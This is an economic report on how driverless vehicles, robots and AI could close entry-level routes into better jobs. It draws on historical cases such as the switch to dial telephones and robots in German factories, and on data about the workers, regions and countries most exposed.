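### Driverless vehicles, checkouts and kitchens

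Taxi driving is another job that people can start without much experience. Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

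A driverless car can work day and night, so each one might do the work of two or three drivers. If so, today's fleet would replace 8,000 to 12,000 drivers, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the 780,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs that Acemoglu and colleagues counted in 2018. A fleet of 20,000 would replace 5 to 8 percent. Fewer drivers would lose work if cheaper or more convenient rides attracted new customers. The national effect is still small, but drivers in the first few cities to get driverless cars could be affected much sooner.

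Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in little more than two months, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Stumpf adds that a larger fleet will need more teleoperators, who help the cars remotely. Teleoperation is a new job, but companies run driverless cars partly because one person can oversee several of them.

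Driverless trucks could do more damage to upward mobility, because truck driving is one of the better jobs that low-wage workers most often move into. The self-driving truck company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. Long highway trips are simpler to automate than city deliveries, and new truck drivers often start with long-distance work because local jobs tend to go to experienced drivers. Driverless trucks could therefore eliminate the jobs where new drivers usually start long before they threaten the jobs of most existing drivers.

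Stores and fast-food restaurants can employ fewer people at the counter without using robots, because customers do part of the work themselves at self-checkout machines and ordering screens. Cashier is the first job in the example that opened this account of the job ladder, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US cashiers to fall by about a tenth between 2024 and 2034.

Kitchen work is harder to automate because it combines many small tasks. Suppose a kitchen job consists of 20 tasks, each needing its own $50,000 machine. Replacing the worker would cost $1 million, which no small restaurant would pay. But if a general-purpose robot, such as a humanoid, cost $100,000 and could do 18 of the 20 tasks, a restaurant might buy several and keep one person to do the two tasks the robots can't.

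This is why advances in general-purpose robots could matter more to low-skilled workers than the number of robots in use. A shelf-carrying robot needs a warehouse designed around it, but a robot that could learn new tasks from software could work in existing kitchens, stockrooms and hotels. If such robots became cheap and reliable, manual work would offer much less protection from automation than it does now.

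### Which manual jobs lead to better pay

For a worker who cannot get an office job, the best alternatives are manual jobs that lead to higher pay. The table shows what people usually need to enter each occupation and its median pay in May 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Occupation | Median annual pay | Usual way in |
|---|---:|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | $35,000 | Brief training, often on the job |
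| Nursing assistant | $40,000 | A course of at least 75 hours and an exam |
| Licensed practical nurse | $62,000 | About a year of study and a license |
| Registered nurse | $94,000 | Two to four years of study and a license |
| Electrician | $62,000 | A paid apprenticeship of four or five years and, in most states, a license |

Health care has well-paid jobs, but workers can't reach them through experience alone. An aide with ten years' experience still has to go back to school to become a practical nurse. Suppose a nursing assistant gives up a year's pay of $40,000 and spends $12,000 on tuition. If she earns $22,000 a year more once qualified, she recovers the cost in less than two and a half years, but she first has to live for a year without wages. If she studies part-time while working, she loses less income but waits longer for the raise.

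Personal care aides who become nursing assistants earn only about $5,000 more a year, and the large raises come later, after the courses that aides can least afford. This may help explain why aides moved up less often than retail salespeople in the Brookings data.

An apprentice electrician avoids this problem because she earns a wage while she learns, and her pay rises as she progresses. The difficulty is getting a place. Contractors take on apprentices when they have enough work, so there would be fewer openings if data-center construction slowed. A cashier in a town with little construction may find no openings nearby.

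Licenses limit entry to occupations such as nursing and electrical work, which protects the people who get in from competition. If 1,000 former office workers in a city start looking for other jobs, they cannot become nurses or electricians next month, but they can apply at once to warehouses, restaurants, cleaning companies and home care agencies. The extra competition would therefore reach the least protected jobs first and reduce pay there most.

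Robots could make this worse. They can work more easily in warehouses than in private homes, where electricians find different wiring in every wall and aides have to help frail people out of bathtubs. Among jobs that need little training, warehouse work and taxi driving are exposed to both robots and extra applicants. Home care is safer from robots for now, but it pays little, and workers often can't move up without further study. Most of the manual jobs that combine good pay with the most protection, such as nursing and electrical work, would take a cashier years of training to enter.

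## What happened when earlier machines removed entry-level jobs

Machines have taken over large entry-level occupations before. In several cases, economists have studied the people who already held the jobs separately from those who would have taken them later, and the two groups often fared very differently.

### The telephone operators who lost their jobs

In 1920, a telephone call needed an operator to plug a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Operating a telephone company's switchboard was the most common job in any single industry for American women aged 16 to 20. About 40 percent of operators left each year, which meant that far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. By one estimate, 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

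Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed machines that connected local calls when customers turned a dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,845 smaller US cities, 261 of which had switched to dialing by 1940. They dated each switch using AT&T's archives and local newspapers, then used census records to compare changes in cities that switched with changes in cities that had not. The timing was partly accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

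The number of young white American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a switch. That removed about 2 percent of all jobs held by this group. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

Individual operators were hard to follow because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to find about 27,000 of them in the next census, ten years later. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

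Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later. That figure is much smaller than the fall in young operators because most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. Few found other work in the telephone industry. Operators over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

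### The women who came after them

The estimated change in the employment rate of women who reached working age after the switch was close to zero, though the data cannot firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The table gives the change in the percentage of working women in each occupation after a switch.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 (percentage points) | Ages 21–25 (percentage points) |
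|---|---:|---:|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Teenagers mostly took restaurant jobs, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations that working teenagers held fell by about 2 percent. Only about two in every hundred of them had lost the chance to be an operator, so if the fall was concentrated among those two, their pay cut was large.

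Telephone operating survived as an occupation, but it largely stopped being a first job. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which were harder and needed experienced people. Young white American-born women made up 69 percent of telephone company operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940. The total number of operators still rose from 135,000 to 153,000 over that period because the telephone network grew, so total employment alone would not have shown the loss of entry-level jobs. The same could happen in customer service.

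### Robots in German factories

German manufacturers adopted industrial robots early and in large numbers, mainly to make cars. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records to study 402 local labor markets between 1994 and 2014. They did not know how many robots each area had, so they predicted the number from the area's industries. For example, they expected an area with many car workers in 1994 to gain many robots.

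One study estimates that each robot removed 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about two in other sectors, so total employment barely changed. Both estimates are uncertain, and under the study's more cautious statistical method either could be due to chance.

The losses fell mainly on people who did not yet work in manufacturing. Of every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, 53 would have gone to people who entered the labor market after 1994. Another 30 would have gone to people from other sectors, other areas or outside employment. Existing manufacturing workers accounted for only 17.

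Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their original plant. About three-quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation within the plant, typically moving to better-paid work with fewer routine tasks. But robots also made workers less likely to move to another manufacturer. Workers could do well if their employer found them a new role, but those who hoped to move up by changing factories had fewer openings.

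Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 people who had worked in manufacturing in 1994. They compared workers in industries that added many robots (the 75th percentile) with workers in industries that added few (the 25th). Over 20 years, the more exposed workers earned less in total by about 9 percent of one year's pay, a difference that could be due to chance. Machine operators lost about 41 percent of one year's pay, or roughly 2 percent a year. All the workers had been in their job for at least two years at the start, so we can learn little from the averages about people with weaker ties to an employer.

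The researchers suggest that strong job protection shifted the losses from existing workers to young people, but their comparison of regions only partly supports this. In regions with above-median union membership, plants kept more of their workers, as this explanation predicts. However, young people also lost fewer manufacturing jobs there than in less unionized regions, and they bore about half of the total loss in both. Protecting existing workers therefore does not seem to have increased young people's losses, although the two kinds of region may have differed in other ways.

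Young people in areas with more robots took jobs in services instead. They also became more likely to get a university degree and less likely to complete an apprenticeship. In an area with average exposure, robots raised the share of graduates among workers aged 30 or under by about half a percentage point. The study does not separate young people who gained a degree from those who lost access to a factory job without gaining one, and the second group could have ended up worse off.

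### Fewer ways into routine work

In the United States, routine jobs have declined gradually since the 1980s. Economists call a job routine if workers can do it by following well-defined procedures. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) counts sales, office, production, construction and transport work as routine.

The researchers used the Current Population Survey to track people from month to month between 1976 and 2012. They then calculated how many people would have had routine jobs if certain moves into or out of those jobs had continued at their earlier rates. For instance, they could assume that unemployed people kept finding office jobs as often as before, while everything else changed as it actually did.

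Three changes explain nearly two-thirds of the decline. Unemployed people became less likely to find routine jobs, and so did people outside the labor force. Routine workers also became more likely to leave the labor force. The first two changes were especially important after the 2008 financial crisis. A summary of the research on VoxEU reports that changes in how often people quit or lost routine jobs explain very little, and that entry fell most among people aged 16 to 34. A separate study by Christopher Smith of the Federal Reserve also found that fewer young people were entering these jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *A polarized future for our labor market?*

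Most of the decline in routine manual and office work came from people being less likely to enter these jobs than similar people had been in earlier decades. Changes in the makeup of the population, including aging and rising education, account for at most 30 percent of the decline in routine manual work and less than 10 percent of the decline in routine office work.

Many of these people did not find an equally good alternative. *The dynamics of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Nekarda and colleagues, 2020), the later version of the study, finds that lower entry into routine work explains a substantial part of the rise in the number of Americans neither working nor looking for work. Most of the decline in routine employment was among less-educated men and among women with intermediate education, according to Cortes (2019). These groups increasingly worked in low-paid manual jobs or did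 not work at all.

People already in routine office jobs tended to do better. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues report in *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (2014) that these workers, many of them educated women, often moved up to better occupations. Men who stayed in routine jobs had slower wage growth than men who left, including those who left for less skilled manual work. But the men who left may have had better prospects to begin with.

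This case is the closest to the cashier's route into office work, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers put all sales and office jobs in one group, so they don't count a cashier who becomes a customer-service representative as having moved. It is also unclear how much of the decline machines caused. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, presents a model in which automation alone explains a relatively small part of the fall in routine work and the accompanying rise in low-paid manual work and joblessness. Companies also moved some routine work abroad.

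Even so, the pattern resembles the recent one in occupations exposed to AI, where Dominski and colleagues found that the drop in hiring mostly affected people who had been out of work.

### The middle-paid jobs that cities once offered

For several decades after the Second World War, a worker without a degree could often raise her pay by moving to a large city, where many office and production jobs paid more than the work available elsewhere. In research published in 2019 and 2020, David Autor found that automation, and to a lesser extent foreign trade, had removed most of these jobs. City workers without degrees moved toward cleaning, food service and other low-paid work, and much of the extra pay cities had once offered them disappeared.

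Nationally, the share of workers without degrees who had middle-skill jobs fell from 43 to 29 percent in the nearly four decades after 1980, according to VoxEU's *Work of the past, work of the future*. The share who had high-skill jobs rose only from 15.4 to 16.8 percent, so about nine-tenths of the shift was toward low-paid work. Graduates also left middle-skill jobs, but equal shares moved into higher- and lower-skill work.

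These figures compare the whole workforce at different dates, so they do not show whether a clerk lost her job and became a cleaner or a younger woman started as a cleaner because nobody was hiring clerks. Autor also calculates that the shift between occupations does not explain why graduates' wages pulled so far ahead of everyone else's after 1980. Changes in pay within occupations also mattered, so keeping the middle-skill jobs would not have closed the gap on its own.

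### Why some newcomers found good jobs and others did not

Young women found other work after the switch to dialing because other employers were hiring them. Savings on telephone calls cannot explain this hiring, since AT&T usually raised its charges after a switch and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that some of these employers had wanted office staff for years but could not compete with the telephone company for workers.

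New jobs did not appear everywhere. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Results were also worse in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. A newcomer's prospects therefore depended on the state of the local economy and on whether its growing industries would hire her. This is a concern for the United States today, where hiring has been slow for several years.

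The women who would have become operators were also well qualified for office work. The telephone company wanted high-school graduates with clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and patience with irritable customers, much as a law office would have. These women did not seem to push other people out of secretarial and restaurant jobs, whereas graduates may have displaced less educated workers after 2000. Many Americans shut out of routine jobs in recent decades faced a harder problem, because much of the growth in better-paid work was in jobs that required a degree. Some young people in Germany responded to this problem by getting a degree.

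Pay in the new jobs is harder to judge. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages after a switch, but their data are too limited to rule out a fall of 10 percent. In Germany, most of the new jobs were in services for other businesses, a category that includes both computing and cleaning.

None of these studies shows whether the replacement jobs led to better ones. A census records that a woman worked in a restaurant in 1930, but not whether she would have earned more by 1940 if she had started as a switchboard operator.

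### How far the cases apply to AI

Feigenbaum and Gross give several reasons to think their findings are relevant today. Telephone operators made up about as large a share of working women as cashiers or customer-service workers do of today's workforce. Operator jobs also disappeared more abruptly than most jobs now at risk are likely to, and dialing only replaced workers, whereas AI can also help them. If local economies could absorb that shock, they may be able to absorb a slower one. AI could also create more demand for other work than dialing did, by making many goods and services cheaper.

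On the other hand, AI can do many related jobs at once. Among women aged 16 to 25, growth in secretarial, typing and office-machine work made up for about 38 percent of the operators' jobs lost. If a machine had taken over office work at the same time, those new jobs might not have existed. Secretarial and customer-service jobs are both highly exposed to AI, so a customer-service representative who loses her job to a chatbot and looks for office work may find that employers are using similar software to replace office staff.

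The number of jobs lost also matters. Suppose a town has 1,000 young workers and a machine removes 20 of their jobs, all in one occupation. Other employers would need to employ only 2 percent more young people to make up the loss. If AI removed 100 jobs, they would need to employ 11 percent more. A loss of that size is possible, because office support and sales together employ about 23 percent of young American workers without degrees.

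Dialing arrived city by city, so telephone operators could also move to a city that had not yet switched. The most experienced operators became somewhat more likely to move away after their own city switched. Companies everywhere can buy the same AI system in the same month, so moving may not help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

This difference also limits what we can learn from the telephone and robot studies. Both compare places that automated more with places that automated less, so they show how a local economy adjusts when the rest of the country is changing more slowly. They cannot show what would have happened if every city had automated at once. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are a poor guide to national effects.

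AI may also spread faster than automatic switchboards did. AT&T did not finish replacing its manual switchboards until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) explains that operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. Preparing a single exchange usually took two or three years. Companies that adopt AI also have to reorganize, for example by connecting it to their customer records, but they do not have to install a new telephone in every home. A fast transition could affect teenagers who have already chosen their training, while a slower one would give them time to choose differently.

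The most important difference may be how many kinds of work the machine can learn. A telephone exchange could connect calls but could not take a doctor's notes, so an employer who found a new use for office staff in the 1920s had to hire a person. AI can already do much of that office work, and a more capable system might learn a new task almost as soon as an employer thought of it, so the employer may be able to give the work to AI from the start. Robots that could learn new tasks would have the same effect on restaurant work, where most of the teenagers went.

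## Which groups would be most affected

Marketing managers and secretaries are about equally exposed to AI, scoring 60 and 59 percent on the 2023 ratings of what language models can do. But these scores do not account for savings or nearby employers, and a manager who lost her job would probably have more of both than a secretary.

Exposure scores also leave out people who hope to move into an exposed job. If employers stop hiring secretaries, a cashier who wanted to become one loses that chance, even though AI has not changed her own work. Groups differ in whether they mainly risk losing their current job or the one they would move to next.

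### How well workers could cope with losing a job

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 US occupations on adaptive capacity. An occupation scores higher if its typical worker has more savings, measured as wealth excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus debts such as credit-card balances. Transferable skills also raise the score. They are measured by comparing each occupation's skills with those of every other occupation, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. An occupation also scores higher if its workers live in areas with many jobs per square mile, and lower if a large share of them are 55 or older.

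Manning and Aguirre express each characteristic as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below average, and give all four equal weight:

average = (z savings + z skills + z density − z age) / 4.

An occupation's final score is the percentage of US workers in occupations with a lower average. Suppose an occupation is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean on savings, 0.1 above on skills, 0.4 below on density and 1.2 above on its share of older workers. The share of older workers counts as negative, so the average is −0.5. If 20 percent of workers are in occupations with lower averages, the occupation's score is 20.

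Research on people who lost their jobs supports including each characteristic, but weighting them equally is a simplification. For example, savings let people search longer, but most studies of severance pay and extended unemployment benefits find little effect on pay in the next job.

Manning and Aguirre then looked for occupations in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity. Only 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, were in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million would be. Highly exposed workers have higher adaptive capacity than average largely because they tend to have more savings and to live in areas with more jobs. The table shows some of the occupations.

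| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

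General office clerks and secretaries make up 4.2 million of the 6.1 million. Receptionists fall just outside the bottom quarter, and raising the cutoff from 25 to 30 percent would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists. Another version of the study, a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre that covers 300 occupations, puts the total at 3.3 million. Clerical and administrative workers dominate in both versions, so the group's makeup is more certain than its size.

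Customer-service representatives are not among the 6.1 million, even though the cashier in the earlier example needs a job like theirs to move up. Manning and Aguirre designed the index to identify workers for whom losing a job would be especially hard, not the jobs that other people need to advance.

The index may also overstate how well some office workers could adapt. A payroll clerk's score rises because her skills fit other clerical jobs, but AI may reduce hiring in those jobs at the same time. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the evidence behind the index comes mainly from local job losses and may be a worse guide if AI affects many related occupations at once.

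### Workers without degrees

Heck and colleagues estimate that about 3.5 million workers without four-year degrees are in occupations with both high exposure to AI and low adaptive capacity, making up 67 percent of all workers in those occupations. This implies a total of about 5.2 million, lower than Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million, probably because Heck and colleagues used Anthropic's measure of exposure.

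Their other figures suggest how much a degree matters. Among highly exposed workers, 22 percent of those without degrees are in low-capacity occupations, compared with about 8 percent of graduates.

The real gap may be wider, because the index gives every secretary the same score, even though a secretary without a degree probably has less savings than one with a degree. But less educated workers do not always lose more pay after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which graduates' wages fell by 20 percent after they lost their jobs, while high-school dropouts' wages fell by only 3 percent. Dropouts may have had less pay to lose. A Swedish study, however, found smaller losses among more educated workers.

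Another 19.5 million workers without degrees have low adaptive capacity but are not highly exposed, so language models are less of a threat to their current jobs. Some of them will have hoped to move into an exposed office job, though, and many probably have too little saved to train for a different kind of work.

A worker can also lose the chance to move up when the number of openings has not changed. Heck told senators about a man who used AI to learn technical skills and write stronger applications, but then received almost instant automated rejections. This is only one case, but it shows how AI could improve a worker's skills and still make it harder for him to get his next job.

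### Where the exposed jobs are

In the Palm Bay area of Florida, 35.5 percent of workers without degrees who hold gateway jobs are in highly exposed ones, compared with 32.8 percent in Albany, New York, and 24 percent in Milwaukee. Heck and colleagues do not clearly state which group these percentages describe, but it is most likely gateway workers without degrees, because the national figure for that group is 29 percent. As a share of all workers without degrees, the national figure would be about 16 percent, well below even Milwaukee's.

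Florida's fast-growing service economy and the state capitals of the Northeast employ many office staff. Heck and colleagues suggest that gateway jobs in the Midwest may more often be in operations and logistics. If so, some of Milwaukee's workers are at less risk from chatbots but at more risk from warehouse robots.

Manning and Aguirre find a different regional pattern because they also consider how well workers could cope. The share of workers who are exposed to AI and have little capacity to cope is highest in college towns and small state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Across 927 areas, this share ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent, but in nine in ten areas it is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent.

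Those percentages probably understate the regional differences. The index gives a clerk in Laramie the same score as one in Chicago, although the clerk in Laramie has far fewer other employers to try.

### Women in clerical work

Manning and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers, or about 5.2 million, are women.

Women are also more exposed in most other countries. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published an exposure index with Poland's National Research Institute. As Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) explain in *Disruption without Dividend?*, researchers scored how far generative AI could automate each of nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models. An occupation is in the highest of four exposure levels if its tasks have consistently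 high scores.

UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide are at this highest level, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries, the figure for women is 9.6 percent, nearly three times the share for men. ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* describes its estimates as an upper limit on the employment that AI could affect if employers used it fully.

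In a 2026 brief, the ILO found that 16 percent of female-dominated occupations were in the highest categories of exposure to AI, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones. This is mainly because women do much more of the world's clerical work, while men more often work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades.

Women who already have clerical jobs mainly risk losing them or seeing them get worse. The ILO's researchers think that these jobs are unlikely to disappear entirely but that partial automation could leave workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant pay and less security.

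Women who work in shops and care homes risk losing the chance to move into office jobs. Their alternatives can also cost more than men's, because nursing students often pay for their courses, while apprentices in the mostly male building trades earn a wage.

### Young people without degrees

Young people mostly risk losing the chance to move up later, because many of them do not yet hold the jobs that AI could take. In the US survey data described earlier, fewer young workers without degrees were entering occupations exposed to AI. Counts of displaced workers do not include a 19-year-old who never gets an office job.

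The adaptive-capacity index doesn't capture this loss either. Occupations with few older workers score higher because young people who lose a job usually recover better than older people, but their recovery is often incomplete. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which young men who had lost their jobs earned 18.3 percent less at first, and 9.1 percent less after five years, than they otherwise would have.

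In some countries, young workers are also more likely than older workers to hold exposed jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that in upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 are in jobs at high risk of automation, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Young people there could lose the jobs they have now as well as jobs they would have taken later.

### Older clerical workers

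For a secretary in her late fifties, the danger is losing the job she has. So far, US payroll records show that older workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has held up. If layoffs did spread, she would probably struggle to find another job. Around the time of the Great Recession, Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Other research that Manning and Aguirre cite found that older workers' earnings fell more than twice as much as younger workers'.

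Older people are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation. This can be sensible, because someone who finishes a course at 60 has only a few years to earn back its cost. Some can live on savings or retire early, but one study found that older people with little wealth had lasting symptoms of depression after losing a job.

A young worker may lose about as much in total as an older one. Suppose a 25-year-old cashier never gets the office job she would otherwise have had, and earns $2,000 a year less for 40 years. She loses $80,000. A 58-year-old secretary who earns $45,000, spends a year out of work and then earns 20 percent less until she retires at 65 loses $99,000. But almost half of the secretary's loss comes in the first year, when she may be unable to pay her bills, while the cashier might never know that she had lost anything.

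### Racial and ethnic groups, and immigrants

There is much less evidence about race, ethnicity and immigration. Neither Manning and Aguirre nor Heck and colleagues break down their totals in this way. Even with such a breakdown, the index would not show differences within an occupation, because it gives every worker the score of a typical worker in that occupation. There is still reason to expect unequal losses, although they have not been measured here. Black and Hispanic families in the United States have much less wealth on average than white families, so a Black secretary who lost her job might have less to live on than the index implies.

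The use of AI in hiring may also put workers' future job moves at risk. In its 2026 brief, the ILO warns that AI systems trained on biased data have disadvantaged women in recruitment, and that race, ethnicity and migration status can add to the harm. People who move up by changing employers are especially vulnerable because each new company screens them.

Immigrants' prospects probably depend on their English and their schooling. Those who speak little English already have limited access to call-center work. Translation software might open more jobs to them, much as a speech-to-text chatbot helped hearing-impaired couriers in China. But the same software threatens interpreting and translation jobs, which use languages that many immigrants speak. Interpreters and translators have an exposure score of 82 percent and an adaptive capacity of only 29. Immigrants with foreign degrees that US employers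 do not recognize may need the same gateway jobs as workers without degrees, even though surveys count them as graduates.

### Office work in poorer countries

Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 32 percent of employment in high-income countries is exposed to generative AI to some degree, compared with about 15 percent in low-income countries. But the exposed office jobs are among the best that poorer countries have. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people, especially women, a way into good employment. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could close this route in poorer countries before it has fully opened, so that people there lose the chance to move into jobs that would otherwise have been created.

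Differences in internet access could make the harm arrive before the benefits. Office workers whose tasks AI could automate are usually online already, so employers could replace them fairly quickly. Workers whom AI could help are more often offline. In the countries studied, AI would mainly assist workers in about 442 million jobs, and 67 million of those workers have no internet access. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

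The poorest people rarely have exposed jobs. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have such jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Across low-income countries, 13.2 percent of college graduates are in jobs at high risk of automation, versus less than 3 percent of all workers.

Even these numbers may overstate the danger, because people with the same job title do less analytical work in poorer countries. A clerk who spends much of her day carrying paper files between offices is harder to replace with a chatbot than one who updates a database.

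### Call centers in India and the Philippines

For more than a decade, call centers gave many people in poorer countries a dependable start in office work, according to Revelio Labs. India is the largest provider of such outsourced services, followed by the Philippines.

Contact centers and related firms in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 60,000 more than the year before, according to industry figures in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The president of the association that published the figures said the growth counters the common belief that AI displaces workers.

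However, job growth is slowing. Employment rose by about 110,000 in 2024, to 1.62 million, according to the Daily Tribune (2025), but the association expects only about 50,000 more jobs in 2026. Revenue grew by 6.9 percent in 2025 and employment by less than 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3 percent. AI may be helping firms take on more work without hiring in proportion, although higher prices could also explain these figures.

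The wider outsourcing industry had 1.89 million workers in 2025, according to its trade body, IBPAP. It once aimed to employ 2.5 million by 2028, but its best-case target is now 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that the cut is partly a correction of an unrealistic goal, since reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year. Even the lower target requires about 4 percent a year, while the industry forecast for 2026 is 2.6 percent. US proposals to discourage companies from sending call-center work abroad could also be delaying new contracts.

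Software services show one of the clearest signs of weak hiring in India. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that the country's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The firms still had to replace people who left, so they hired more people than the net figure shows.

Voice AI is also taking over routine calls in India, such as password resets and order queries. According to Ravindran and colleagues, a human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute (roughly 9 to 24 US cents), while a professionally managed voice AI costs 4 to 9 rupees. They describe the human as four to five times as expensive, but at the midpoints of those ranges the human costs only about twice as much.

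AI's cost advantage over Indian call-centre agents may not last. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research company Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030. At 14 rupees a minute, $3 pays for about 18 minutes of an Indian agent's time. Callers who have several problems at once or switch between languages as they talk also still need a person.

It is unclear how much work is leaving offshore call centers overall. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-center employment is still rising quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Revelio's finding that growth in middle-income countries has stalled or reversed.

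Many people in these jobs have degrees, so they are not low-skilled in that sense. In an older survey by the Philippine Statistics Authority, 82.6 percent of entry-level outsourcing vacancies required at least some college, and employers preferred graduates for another 14.7 percent. That left about 3 percent for people who had only finished high school. Indian call centers serving foreign customers have also long recruited graduates.

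*Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) found that exposure to AI was highest among college-educated, young, urban and female workers, and that outsourcing had the largest share of jobs at risk of displacement. As long as the Philippine outsourcing industry keeps growing, most of its agents will probably keep their jobs. A slowdown in hiring would first hurt young people who had hoped to join the industry, including those who started college but didn't finish.

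People who never went to college seldom had access to call-center jobs. They could still lose out if graduates who cannot find those jobs start applying for work in shops and hotels, as US graduates may have done after 2000.

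## What training, subsidies and hiring rules can do

Governments can pay for training, subsidize employers that take on beginners, or press employers to change whom they consider. Which of these would help a cashier depends on what is keeping her out of an office job. If the call center in the earlier example hires 19 people instead of 30, training more applicants does not increase the number of jobs there. If it has openings but can no longer afford to teach beginners, a subsidy might help. If she could already do the work but the company insists on a degree, she needs it to drop that requirement, not a course or a subsidy.

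### Training for particular industries

Government training programs for disadvantaged Americans have a mixed record. Job Corps, a large federal program for young people, had no significant effect on employment or earnings after 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Long-run labor market effects of the Job Corps program*.

Sectoral programs, which train people for jobs in one industry, have often done better. Usually a local nonprofit picks an industry where employers are hiring, screens applicants, teaches job skills and workplace habits, and helps trainees find a position. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations covering 6,465 people, most of them on low incomes and without degrees. In each evaluation, some eligible applicants were randomly offered a place, and the others could look for training elsewhere.

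The table shows how much more the people offered a place earned than the others. Per Scholas was one of WorkAdvance's four sites.

| Program | Main fields | Gain in year 2 | Latest gain | Cost per person |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 30% (year 7) | $28,290 |
| Project QUEST | Nursing and other health care | None (most still studying) | 15–20% (years 9–14) | $14,400 |
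| WorkAdvance, all sites | IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation, environmental cleanup | 14% | 12% (year 6) | $4,500–$7,500 |
| Per Scholas | IT support | 26% | 5% (year 10) | $8,000 |

The costs are in different years' dollars, and the WorkAdvance range is net of the cost of the comparison group's services. Employers paid 59 percent of Year Up's cost in return for interns. The fourth evaluation covered programs in Boston, Milwaukee and New York and found a 29 percent gain in the second year.

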